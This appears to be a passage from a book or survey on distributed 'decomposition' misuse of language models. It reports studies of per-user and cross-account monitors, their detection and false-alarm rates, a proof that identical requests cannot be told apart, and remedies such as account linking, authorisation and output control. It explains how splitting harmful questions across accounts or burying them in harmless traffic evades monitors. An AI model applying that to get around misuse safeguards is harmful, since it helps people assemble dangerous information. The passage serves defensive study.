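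They tested the system on parts of difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that well-guarded models refuse to answer and, for comparison, on parts of related questions that the same models answer. Their simulated users had made between 10 and 400 requests. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a smaller guard model they had trained on such parts, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

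False alarms increased considerably when harmful requests made up only a small share of a user's history. One possible reason is that the list ranks requests by how suspicious each looks alone, so a part that looks innocent may drop off the list before the part that completes it arrives. In the house example, a request for an address may score no higher than a request for a recipe.

Brown and colleagues also plotted the hidden states of Llama-3-8B for different kinds of prompt. Prompts that disguised a whole harmful question lay close to the questions that models refuse. The parts of split questions lay mostly among the harmless questions, and they looked more harmless when a question was split into more parts. This is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional plot can distort distances between states with thousands of dimensions. But we would expect this pattern if each part really is an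 ordinary request, and a safe set drawn around harmless requests would then include most of the parts.

A record for each user fails when the parts arrive through different accounts. In their 2026 study, Brown and colleagues therefore built a monitor that compares requests from all accounts. It works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the current request and its context a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
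2. Another model converts the context into a vector e. The system finds the group of earlier requests whose centre c_j has the largest dot product e · c_j, and starts a new group if even this value is too low.
3. The group stores its most suspicious requests. If the current request scores high enough, or if the highest scores in the group add up to more than a threshold, the system calls for a closer review.
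4. A language model reads the current request together with the suspicious ones in its group and decides whether to refuse it.

Comparing a new request with the group centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request. About 99% of requests never reached the last step, so they took barely longer than with the standard monitor.

The tests mixed simulated attacks on cybersecurity exercises with ordinary coding and web conversations. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

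| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One context at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Groups across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One context at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Groups across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The grouped monitor caught more campaigns than the standard monitor at similar false alarm rates, but much of its success didn't depend on the record. The standard monitor read one context at a time and still caught three quarters of the campaigns in the easier setting, so each of those campaigns had at least one part that looked harmful on its own. The difference between the two monitors, around ten percentage points, is the better estimate of what the record added.

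When most traffic is harmless, even a low false-alarm rate interrupts many harmless conversations. At a ratio of 100 to 1, 272 harmful conversations come with 27,200 harmless ones, and a false-alarm rate of 1.47% interrupts about 400 of the harmless ones. A public service would probably have a far higher ratio. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of grouping shrank as harmless traffic increased, and they state that the monitor does not solve distributed misuse.

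Grouping also depends on the parts being similar. Two requests that name the same family would probably end up in one group, but a question about when a cat-sitter starts work might not be grouped with a question about a street address, even though the answers together are harmful. The experiments used cybersecurity tasks, whose parts tend to share technical vocabulary, so they provide little evidence about combinations of unrelated facts.

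### Identical requests with different outcomes

Reading both texts together removes the obstacle in the all-combinations condition, but it doesn't reveal who will read the answers. Suppose one account asks a provider for the address and another asks for the week. Both accounts could belong to the same burglar, or they could belong to a plumber and a cat-sitter who never meet. The words, account details and request times would be the same in either case.

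With the same random draws, the model computes the same hidden states and writes the same texts in both worlds. A monitor that uses only these requests, states and texts therefore makes the same decision in both, so it can't withhold the week from the burglar without also withholding it from the cat-sitter. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that when the same requests can occur with or without someone combining the answers, a service can't distinguish the two cases using anything it computes from those requests, including activations.

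This limit exists because the relevant fact is what people do after they receive the text. A larger model, a more sensitive probe or a longer record of the same requests can't supply that fact. By contrast, when the probes and safe sets discussed earlier failed, the relevant fact was often somewhere in the model's state, and a better classifier might have found it.

The limit applies fully only when the requests are identical in both worlds. Real burglars and plumbers may phrase their questions differently or ask them at different times, and monitors that group requests can use these differences. Where no differences remain, the provider can still decide based on how common each case is. If one in 1,000 such pairs of requests comes from a burglar, refusing every pair prevents one harmful combination and blocks 999 harmless ones. A provider might accept that ratio for parts of a weapon design,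 but probably not for holiday dates.

### Remedies and their costs

To do better, a provider needs information or control beyond the requests themselves. In 1989, Brewer and Nash described an access rule, the Chinese Wall policy, for organisations that already have some of this information. It is meant for firms whose analysts advise competing companies, and it makes an analyst's access to a file depend on what she has already read. She may start with any company's files. After reading one bank's files, she may not open a competing bank's, but she may still open an oil company's.

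The policy amounts to a history variable for each reader. In the house example, it would let each person learn either the address or the week, but not both. Brewer and Nash also restricted what analysts may write, so that an analyst can't copy one bank's confidential information into a file that a colleague working for a competing bank can open. The policy suits a firm that knows its employees and controls its files, but it can't stop two analysts from sharing information in conversation.

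A language-model provider could move closer to this position by linking all of a person's accounts, for example by checking identity documents. The burglar's two requests would then share a record, and the monitor could withhold the week. Linking accounts would also help monitors that keep a record for each user, since they rely on users keeping the same account.

A provider that links accounts and keeps their histories can connect a person's questions about illness, debt and politics to a legal name, which is a serious loss of privacy. Some people have no suitable identity documents, and others, such as victims of abuse or journalists in repressive countries, have good reasons not to show them. The provider could reduce the intrusion by deleting the text and storing only a small record, such as which of the two facts a person has received, but it would then have to know in advance which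 combinations are harmful. Linking accounts also doesn't catch people who work together under their own names.

A provider could check whether a person is authorised to receive an answer, instead of asking what else they have read. The owners of the house could tell the service that the cat-sitter may know which week they will be away. A company could confirm that a security tester has permission to examine its systems, information that individual sessions in the espionage campaign lacked. With such confirmation, the provider would need no record of unrelated conversations.

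Authorisation works best where someone has the right to give permission. No particular person has the right to authorise a question about chemistry, so the provider would have to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. Universities and large companies can prove their status more easily than students, amateurs or small firms, and demanding credentials would exclude many people who mean no harm. The provider can exclude fewer of these people by protecting only one part of a dangerous combination. If 1,000 people a month have good reasons to ask for the address and five have good reasons to ask for the week, protecting the week affects far fewer legitimate users.

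A provider can also control how outputs are used, to keep the parts from reaching anyone who could combine them. A delivery service could use the address to plan a route without displaying it. An agent for security testing could run in a closed environment with tools that connect only to systems whose owners have agreed to the testing. Such restrictions can prevent a harmful action even if the monitor never detects the plan behind it, and they don't require the provider to know everything the user has asked.

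These restrictions are much less useful when the user needs the text itself. Someone who has read an address can remember it, write it down or type it into another company's model. The restrictions also limit legitimate work, since a programmer who may run code only inside the provider's environment can't easily use it in a product. They are probably the most practical of the three remedies for agents that act through tools, because the provider or the system's owner can still refuse the final action. A chatbot's provider loses control of an answer after releasing it, so it has to decide beforehand whether to protect one of the parts.
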